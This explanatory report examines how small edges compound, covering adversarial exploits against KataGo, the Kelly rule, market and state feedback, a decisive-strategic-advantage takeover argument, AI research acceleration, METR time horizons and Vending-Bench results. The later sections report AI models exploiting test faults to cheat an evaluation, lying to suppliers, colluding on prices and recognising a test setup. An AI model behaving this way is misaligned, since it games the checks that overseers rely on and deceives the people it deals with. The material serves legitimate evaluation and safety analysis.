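The gift attack exploits another weakness in KataGo. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and then needs to capture one back. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under this rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

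After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had practiced against. A new adversary still beat it, using less than 5% of the computation the defense had taken. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it, but a person would find these differences slight and all the attacks about equally easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning a general way to tell whether a ring is safe.

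One possible cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighboring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of its three games against professionals, but the cyclic attack also beat it. It even lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against it.

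Self-play is therefore a likely cause, though Tseng and colleagues have not proved it. If both players wrongly treat a ring as safe, neither will attack it, so its owner never loses it and training doesn't correct the mistake. AlphaStar's league, with its many agents and dedicated exploiters, was meant to prevent this sort of problem. Tseng and colleagues consider such methods promising for Go but did not test them.

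### Rare exploits and further training

Such exploits seem to be very rare in normal play. Many people, including many professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their own work. Someone who uses the program to study ordinary games has little reason to worry about them.

An exploit stops being rare once opponents look for it. If endangered rings appear in one ordinary game in ten thousand, they have almost no effect on KataGo's average results, but Pelrine could produce one in most of his games. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the Arena, where thousands of teams lost while one team won ten times in a row.

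Developers can train an agent to resist a known exploit with fairly little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Training also made new attacks harder. At 4,096 simulations per move, the original adversary won 97% of its games, while the new adversary that faced KataGo after nine rounds won 4%. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely.

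None of the programs they tested had reached that point by May 2024. An attacker needs only one variation that works, which other players can then copy with almost no effort, while the defender has to stop variations nobody has found yet. This is especially hard for an agent that stops learning once people start playing it, as OpenAI Five did in the Arena. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program keep learning while its opponents search for weaknesses, though they have not tried this either.

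Keeping a program private would make an attack harder to develop, since these adversaries could query KataGo's network without limit, but it would not necessarily prevent one. Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. People who understood the attack did much better because they could adapt it to the program they were playing.

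## Which conditions for compounding hold outside games

The four agents played games with several helpful properties. The goal was fixed, and a computer could measure it. The agents knew the rules, could easily play many practice games, and made many decisions in each game. In every game except Go, a player could reinvest a lead. Diplomacy was the only game in which several rivals could unite against the leader. The result was final once a game ended. Few contests outside games have all of these properties.

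A trader can measure success by account balance almost as easily as a Go program can count wins. Measuring a government's success is harder because people disagree about what it should achieve. An organization that uses a substitute measure may improve that measure at the expense of its actual goal. OpenAI took this risk when it rewarded OpenAI Five for gaining gold.

Outside games, the rules of a contest are often unclear, and the participants can try to change them. A company that is losing customers can sue its rival or lobby for new regulations. Valve also changed the rules of Dota 2, but only between matches.

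Self-play gave the agents a huge number of practice games. AI systems can practice in a similar way on any task where a computer can check answers quickly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think any sudden acceleration in AI would probably be concentrated in such tasks, including software development and mathematics. Drug trials, however, take years, and wars cannot be repeated for practice.

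An insurer that prices thousands of policies can profit from judging risk slightly better than its competitors. A company that builds one factory every ten years may judge risk just as well and still fail through bad luck.

A company can use its profits to buy machines that bring in more profits, but many advantages don't compound like this. A slightly better surgeon saves more patients than her colleagues, but saving one patient doesn't make the next operation easier.

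Most real contests also have more than two sides. Customers, courts, regulators and foreign governments can help whoever is behind, though they may not want to or may act too late.

Victories outside games are rarely final. A company with the best-selling product has to sell it again next year, and an elected government has to face the voters again. But a bankrupt company or a conquered state may not get another chance, so survival matters more than it does in a series of separate games.

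### Betting with a small edge

A gambler with an edge can still go broke by betting too much. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them. If the wire is always right, he should bet everything and double his money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives him the highest average return, but he will eventually lose a bet and have nothing left.

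Kelly therefore worked out what fraction of his money the gambler should bet. Let p be the chance of winning an even-money bet and f the fraction he stakes. A win multiplies his money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the growth rate per bet approaches

p · ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f)

which is highest when f = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly rule. With a 52% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 4% of his money each time. The table shows what happens to $1,000 after 1,000 such bets.

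| Stake on each bet | Median result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,822 | $2,225 |
| 4% (Kelly rule) | $2,226 | $4,950 |
| 8% | $997 | $24,400 |
| 10% | $364 | $54,200 |
| 20% | Less than one cent | $2.9 million |

A large stake does harm because a win and a loss do not cancel out. A gambler who stakes 20% of his money on each bet, winning one and losing one, ends with 1.2 × 0.8 = 96% of what he had. This shortfall grows roughly with the square of the stake, while the gain from the edge grows only in proportion to it. At about twice the Kelly stake, the two are equal and the money stops growing.

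The average result keeps rising because a few extremely lucky gamblers win enormous sums. At a stake of 20%, about 3% of gamblers would finish ahead, compared with 73% at a stake of 4%.

The rule applies only if the gambler reinvests his winnings. Kelly contrasted him with a man whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. That man should put the whole dollar on the bet with the best expected return, because losing it does not reduce what he can bet next week. OpenAI Five was in a similar position during its public games, because losing one game did not weaken it in the next.

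People often bet badly even when they know the odds. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms. The researchers told them the coin would come up heads 60% of the time and capped their winnings at $250. Under the Kelly rule, they would have bet 20% of their money on heads each time. Instead, 18 people staked everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. 28% of the players lost all or nearly all of their money, and only 21% reached the cap or came close.

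In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, players who always bet between 10% and 20% of their bankroll reached the cap 95% of the time. Comparing the real players with them may be too harsh, because the real players averaged only 119 of the roughly 300 flips possible in half an hour. But slow play does not explain why so many of them went broke.

In financial markets, traders have to estimate the odds themselves. A trader who believes the chance of winning is 55% will stake 10% of their capital under the Kelly rule. If the true chance is 52%, the table shows that the trader will probably lose most of the money. Ziemba, who has studied the rule's use in investing, warns that such errors can lead to bankruptcy. Staking half of what the rule recommends reduces this risk and still keeps about three-quarters of the growth rate.

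It can also take a long time to learn whether an edge is real. Over 2,500 even-money bets, a record of 52% wins is only two standard deviations above chance. A firm that makes hundreds of trades a day can make that many in a couple of weeks. But people told Haghani and Dewey that a stock market investor has to wait 30 years for the equivalent of 30 coin flips.

Using an edge can also make it disappear. Kelly noted that if a bet pays more than it should, other gamblers will place the same bet and drive the odds down. He thought the stock market probably works similarly.

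### Markets with increasing returns

Some products become more attractive as more people use them. A messaging service is more useful when your friends have it too, and a popular operating system attracts more software. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s how such increasing returns could let one product take over a market, even if most people would have preferred another.

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Some customers naturally prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people buy it. Once one is far enough ahead, every later customer chooses it, including those who naturally prefer the other.

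Until then, the lead moves up and down like the stakes in gambler's ruin. Suppose 52% of customers prefer A and a lead of 10 sales is enough for either technology to win over everyone. By the earlier formula, A wins the market 69% of the time. If increasing returns are weaker and a technology needs a lead of 50, A wins 98% of the time. Stronger feedback therefore settles the contest sooner but makes the less popular technology more likely to win.

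The model assumes that no new technology arrives, so a win is permanent. In real markets, new competitors can still enter and displace the leader. Microsoft Windows has led desktop operating systems since the 1990s, but MySpace lost its lead among social networks to Facebook within a few years, even though each new member had made MySpace more useful to the others.

Leaders in ordinary markets often last for decades, but not forever. In a 2000 study, the marketing researcher Peter Golder compared the leading American brands of 1923 with those of 1997 in about a hundred product categories. About a quarter of the early leaders were still in front. At a steady rate, half of the remaining leaders would have lost their place every 37 years. Most of these brands sold everyday consumer goods, which don't become more useful when other people buy them, so the study is weak evidence about markets with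 increasing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop of this kind for AI companies. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the computing power and data to train still better ones. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening. But they note that most of the money AI companies spend comes from investors rather than customers. A company that is behind can therefore buy as much computing power as the leader if investors expect it to catch up. This makes the leader's advantage less likely to grow than if each company could spend only what it earned.

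### States and rising powers

Balance-of-power theory predicts negative feedback between states. If one state threatens to dominate the others, they should arm themselves or form alliances to stop it. European history provides the best-known examples, such as the coalition that finally defeated Napoleon.

Balance-of-power theory fits history outside modern Europe less well. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) collected eight case studies from this history, including Assyria, Rome and ancient China. They concluded that the evidence contradicted much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power. In China, several states competed for more than two centuries before Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE.

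Even the European powers resisted only some leaders. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reports that great powers systematically united against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers that posed a comparable threat of dominance in the wider world.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that when power in the wider world was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Their explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

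In the earlier model, k may stay positive until a state is close to dominating its neighbors, and by then it may be too late to make k negative. If the leader has 40% of all military power, an alliance of everyone else outweighs it by three to two, but if it has 55%, even a perfect alliance is weaker.

The United States is the most recent test of the theory. A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva lists the lack of balancing against the country as one of the theory's two main problems, alongside the historical evidence. Some scholars reply that other states do resist American power in milder ways, which they call soft balancing. Kaufman and colleagues report that critics object that this is just ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name.

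### Could a modest lead in AI become decisive?

In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate the world. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, a lead of a few months might be enough to stop any competing system. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea to before Bostrom's book, to the writer Vernor Vinge and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, who thought that an AI might improve itself dramatically within days or even hours.

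Disagreements about such scenarios often come from unstated assumptions, according to *Paths to singleton*. The argument needs at least five.

1. AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating.
2. The leading project pulls further ahead because its rivals cannot copy its work or catch up in time.
3. Better AI gives that project overwhelming economic or military power.
4. Nobody stops the project before it has this power.
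5. The project uses its power, and its dominance lasts.

If the five premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, there would be only a 17% chance that all five hold. They are not independent, because very fast progress would also make it harder for rivals to catch up and for governments to respond.

**Accelerating progress.** The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion need not follow, even when AI does all the research, if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently harder to find. Their attempt to measure this feedback is the most direct evidence on whether progress would accelerate.

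The strength of the feedback also affects whether a lead grows. Let E be the percentage by which new improvements speed up when the technology becomes 1% better. Suppose two projects have equal resources and learn only from their own work, but one has technology that is 10% better. If E is 1.5, the leader's technology grows at a rate about 5% higher than its rival's, and the percentage gap widens. If E is 0.5, the leader's growth rate is about 5% lower, and the gap narrows. The gap stays the same when E is exactly 1, which is also the point at which progress begins to accelerate without extra resources.

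If AI capabilities double every six months, a developer with a six-month lead is twice as capable as its rival. If they come to double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable, provided the rival learns nothing from the leader. But a rival that can buy or copy the leader's tools will speed up as well, and its lag may shrink from six months to one. The leader would then still be only twice as capable.

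Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, defended this premise against people who thought it unrealistic for one project to pull so far ahead. He argued from historical cases that even gradual progress could produce a decisive lead. He later added a note saying the argument contained a big mistake, so the post is weak support for the premise.

Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* claims that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. But the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not come to dominate the world before the Soviet Union built its own. A supporter could reply that the United States had few bombs at first and chose not to use them against the Soviet Union, and that superintelligence would help with far more than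 weapons.

A separate objection is that AI could become extremely good at improving AI without becoming equally good at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. AI might solve old problems in mathematics while making slow progress in messier fields where results are harder to check. They add that a narrow system might discover better ways of learning, which could then help it in those fields too.

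**Nobody stops it.** States have often failed to unite against a stronger power, or have done so late, which gives this premise some support. Rivals may also have little warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI progress can begin to feed on itself before any acceleration is visible.

Opponents of AI do not need to form a military alliance, because AI depends on large data centers, which people can see and block. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition could slow a leading project, but it could also help a rival in a country where local people have less say.

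**Lasting dominance.** A project would have to keep control of its own AI to benefit from it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI capable of fully building its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Human conquests also give little reason to assume that dominance lasts. The Qin dynasty collapsed about 15 years after defeating its last rival. Supporters of the argument can reply that an AI might be much better than an emperor at preventing rebellions, but this assumes the kind of power the rest of the argument is meant to establish.

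### How strong the feedback in AI research is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is currently about half as strong as needed for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into a single score.

- **From efficiency to capability.** When training becomes 1% more efficient, the same computing power produces a model that scores about 0.065 points higher.
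- **From capability to research effort.** A more capable model makes researchers more productive. This is the step with the least evidence.
- **From research effort to efficiency.** In the long run, 1% more research effort makes training about 1% more efficient. This figure comes from past growth, since efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year.

For a 1% improvement to produce another 1% improvement, each extra point of capability would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

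The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

At that rate, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. So the feedback can more than double the effect of an improvement, but each round adds less than the one before.

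The result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a survey by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also list estimates of how fast training efficiency improves, some well above a factor of three per year. The table applies their formula to some of these figures. A result above 1 means progress would keep accelerating without extra resources.

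| Yearly improvement in training efficiency | Feedback if AI makes researchers 2 times as productive | Feedback if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the two highest estimates passes the threshold. That combined estimate is probably too high, because the table assumes that research inputs still triple each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are growing faster than the table assumes, each unit of input is producing less progress.

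The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, and recent gains may be larger. If the whole fourfold increase came over the last nine of the 16 points, each would have added about 17%, enough to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), describe the calibration as very loose and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

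Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart does not show how much faster research went as a result.

Anthropic has published a measure closer to research skill, comparing its models with human researchers at making decisions about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Research also requires experiments, which take computing power. By one estimate they cite, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. If computing power is scarce, better decisions may make some experiments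 unnecessary without speeding up the rest.

AI may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, where the low-hanging fruit are the easiest improvements. Progress could then come in spurts. If training consists of two processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one, even making that process free would only halve the total cost, and further progress would depend on the other process.

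Cunningham and colleagues propose to measure the feedback better with a randomized trial of how much each increase in model capability adds to research productivity. They also want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models, since outsiders have almost no data on spending to run models.

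## Whether current AI agents keep an advantage over long tasks

AI can take over long projects such as research only if it can finish long tasks. Errors compound over a long task much as a small edge compounds over a long match. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair errors completes a 100-step task 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time. This agent fails the whole task with its first mistake, whereas a gambler who loses an exchange loses one coin and keeps playing.

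An agent that checks its work can do much better. The table covers a hypothetical agent that makes an error in 1% of steps and fixes some share of those errors before they do harm.

| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| Half | 61% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Each time the agent halves its unrepaired errors, it can take on a task about twice as long with the same chance of success.

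Starting again can also help if someone can reliably check the finished work. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds 90% of the time. But attempts are often not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a task may fail the same way every time.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how success falls with the length of a task. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each agent, METR fits a curve of the form

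success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b is the steepness of the fall. The 50% time horizon is h, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. Both describe how hard a task is for people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they are not the length of time an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

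Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Tasks had to be about eleven times shorter for its failure rate to fall from 50% to 20%.

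That is a much larger gap than the simplest model of compounding errors predicts. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, because the agent has to get through both halves. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, which for Opus 4.5 would be about 93 minutes.

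The next table compares this prediction with METR's kind of curve, using the steepness that fits both horizons (b ≈ 0.58).

| Time a person needs | Constant failure rate | Curve through both horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

Compared with the half-life model, the agent fails more of the short tasks and completes more of the long ones.

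### Why the gap between the horizons is so large

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. Suppose Opus 4.5 never failed on half of the tasks, whatever their length, and that on the other half its chance of success halved with every 37 minutes of task length. It would then complete 80% of all 27-minute tasks and 50% of those lasting 4 hours 49 minutes. These results would match both of METR's figures, even though the agent's failure rate stayed constant during each task.

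METR's data partly fit this pattern, though real tasks don't divide so neatly into two groups. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded in all six runs on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If each run had been a coin flip, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

Another explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because the early steps are the riskiest or because agents get better at repairing errors. This would be positive feedback, since progress would make the remaining work safer. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change over time, where a shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate and a lower value means a falling one. The results persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February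 2026), where he put the parameter at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, those values would give the person a 20% chance on a task ten times as long, and the agent only 6%. The agent would do better on short tasks. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting errors. But Ord had pointed out in his first paper that the human results combine people of different ability, which would also flatten the curve. He added in a footnote that tasks of unequal difficulty could flatten the agents' curve too.

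Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like the one for Opus 4.5 fits a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task equally well, provided the tasks vary enough in difficulty. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish between these possibilities.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the explanations. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task, two independent runs both succeed 64% of the time. Under a constant failure rate, one run of an equally difficult task twice as long would also succeed 64% of the time. So requiring two runs to both succeed half the time should cut the ordinary horizon in half, and requiring four should cut it to a quarter. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that requiring four successes shortened the horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4.

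The runs agree with each other more than a constant failure rate predicts. That could mean the failure rate rises during a task as mistakes accumulate. It could also mean difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs, so that most tasks are either well within the agent's reach or well beyond it. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, and some evidence against it for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code, though Zhao checked the results. To settle the question, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

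Some of the gap may come from measurement. A January 2026 note gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). The 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. Improvement on very long tasks flattens the curve, which can lower an agent's 80% horizon even if the agent has become no worse at short tasks.

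Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve. Many of the longest tasks have only estimated times because nobody has completed them under test conditions. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried to account for differences in difficulty and estimated the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. Commenters from METR disputed this. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent agents about twice as long as METR's. He thought Moss had treated errors in the estimated times as real differences in difficulty.

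Nobody can yet say much about higher reliability. According to METR's January note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's, although the two curves fit the existing data about equally well.

### Newer measurements and real work

METR's tasks have become too easy for the strongest agents. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

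Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the horizon depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model exploited faults in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

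*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer, but they did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

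OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its own researchers give to agents, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

Here, too, success falls more slowly with task length than it would at a constant failure rate. If the typical tasks in the two groups took three and six hours, a constant failure rate and 46% success on the shorter ones would give only 21% on the longer ones. The type of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of a model, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over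 as the models improved, so the rise since March may partly reflect that change.

The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these put real horizons far below those on METR's chart. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while a task inside a company may depend on things only the staff know.

### Running a shop for a year

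METR scores each task as a success or a failure, so its results cannot show what an agent does with an early gain. A simulated business can show this, because the agent can use money earned in January to buy inventory in February.

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The original paper, *Vending-Bench* (2025), reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run but was unable to stock the machine in its shortest one. In that run, it searched for a support team that did not exist, sent increasingly urgent emails to executives, and announced that the business had closed. The simulation continued to charge the daily fee, and the model reported the charges as unauthorized.

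The model could have recovered from the original setback. The run collapsed because the model formed a false belief and based its later decisions on it. In the table of compounding errors, every step carries the same risk of error, but here one mistake made later ones much more likely.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version. The model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, sets prices and moves stock from storage to the vending machine. Suppliers may cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

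A model is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year, so it has to buy stock early but stop in time to sell what it has.

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |
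| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

These results, from September 2026, are averages over five or six runs. Andon Labs gives a spread of ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and ±$2,094 for Opus 5, or 7% and 19% of their averages. If these are standard deviations, the best models now perform fairly consistently, but if they are standard errors, individual runs varied by more than twice these amounts. Either way, a small difference in rank is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

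Andon Labs found that the most successful models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse, and got good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

A lower price is a small edge that repeats with every order. On the sixth day of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It falsely told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. If the machine sold ten sodas a day, saving 35 cents on each would add about $1,250 to the balance by the end of the year.

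However, agents could succeed without lying to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models in its title deceived suppliers, but that GPT-6 Astra, which earned the most, never lied. Opus 5.5 invented prices and still earned less than Opus 5.

Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, shows how an agent can fail to use the money it has. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model came twelfth in November. Its orders were too small to get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. It also recognized the test and remembered details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. It was partly right, since Andon Labs had built such problems into the simulation. However, a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently in a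 real shop.

Even a model that reinvests well can expand only so far with one vending machine. Once it has stocked the machine with the right products, more cash brings in few extra customers, just as a StarCraft II player gains nothing from adding workers to a base that already has all it can use. The highest balances therefore probably come more from repeating small gains and avoiding disasters than from snowballing.

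### Rivals and larger businesses

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs ran four games between the three models it tested in September.

| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

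GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. If the three players were equally good, one of them would still win at least three games about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that GPT-6 Sol is better, but it agrees with the results when it played alone. Competition cut GPT-6 Sol's lead over Opus 5.5 from about $5,200 to $2,400. Playing alone, Grok 4.7 earned $1,300 more than Opus 5.5, but in competition it earned slightly less.

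Price wars limit a leader's advantage, because a rival can take its customers by charging less. Agents can avoid this by agreeing on prices, but such agreements break easily. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes games in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price agreement in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered price agreements about thirty times and rejected them every time.

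A model can end with a higher balance than another model and still run a business poorly. *AutoVend* (2026) compares language models with a simple program that follows fixed rules for ordering stock. Each agent manages a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse and pays for each restocking visit. Goods earn nothing until they reach a machine where people want them. Four of the five models did worse than the simple program.

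An agent may have plenty of stock and still lose sales because it sends the stock to the wrong place or pays for too many visits. This is a different problem from bargaining with suppliers. OpenAI Five's opponents in the Arena exploited a similar weakness, since the agent could be richer than they were and still fail to destroy their buildings.

### Language models in strategy games

Games with a clear winner also test whether a model can keep a lead. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose language models, which played without help from chess programs. Grok 4 looked like the strongest player in the early rounds, but in the final it repeatedly gave away pieces, including its queen, and lost 4–0 to OpenAI's o3. Four games are a small sample, but they show how quickly a model can lose a sound position through simple mistakes.

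Researchers often prevent such mistakes by giving the model only part of the work. In *Vox Deorum* (2025), a language model sets the overall strategy for an empire in Civilization V, a game about building cities, technology and armies over hundreds of turns, while the game's ordinary program moves the units. Over 2,327 complete games, two open models performed about as well as the ordinary program did when it also chose the strategy.

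An earlier project, TextStarCraft II (2023), gave language models a written summary of a StarCraft II game and let them choose what to build, while scripts controlled the fighting. The models could beat the game's built-in opponent at its "Harder" setting, which is far below the level of the people AlphaStar played.

In both projects, the language model could benefit from a growing economy without controlling every unit. The results are therefore evidence about macro, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could protect a lead if it also had to fight the battles. Both projects also predate the models that now lead Vending-Bench 2.

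### Whether success in one setting carries over

Newer models tend to be better at many things. The best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month, and METR's time horizons have also grown quickly. If two models were released a year apart, their release dates alone would usually be enough to guess which would do better on either test.

Predictions are less reliable for models released around the same time. Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5 but earned about $1,950 less. Grok 4.7 lost its advantage over Opus 5.5 when the two competed.

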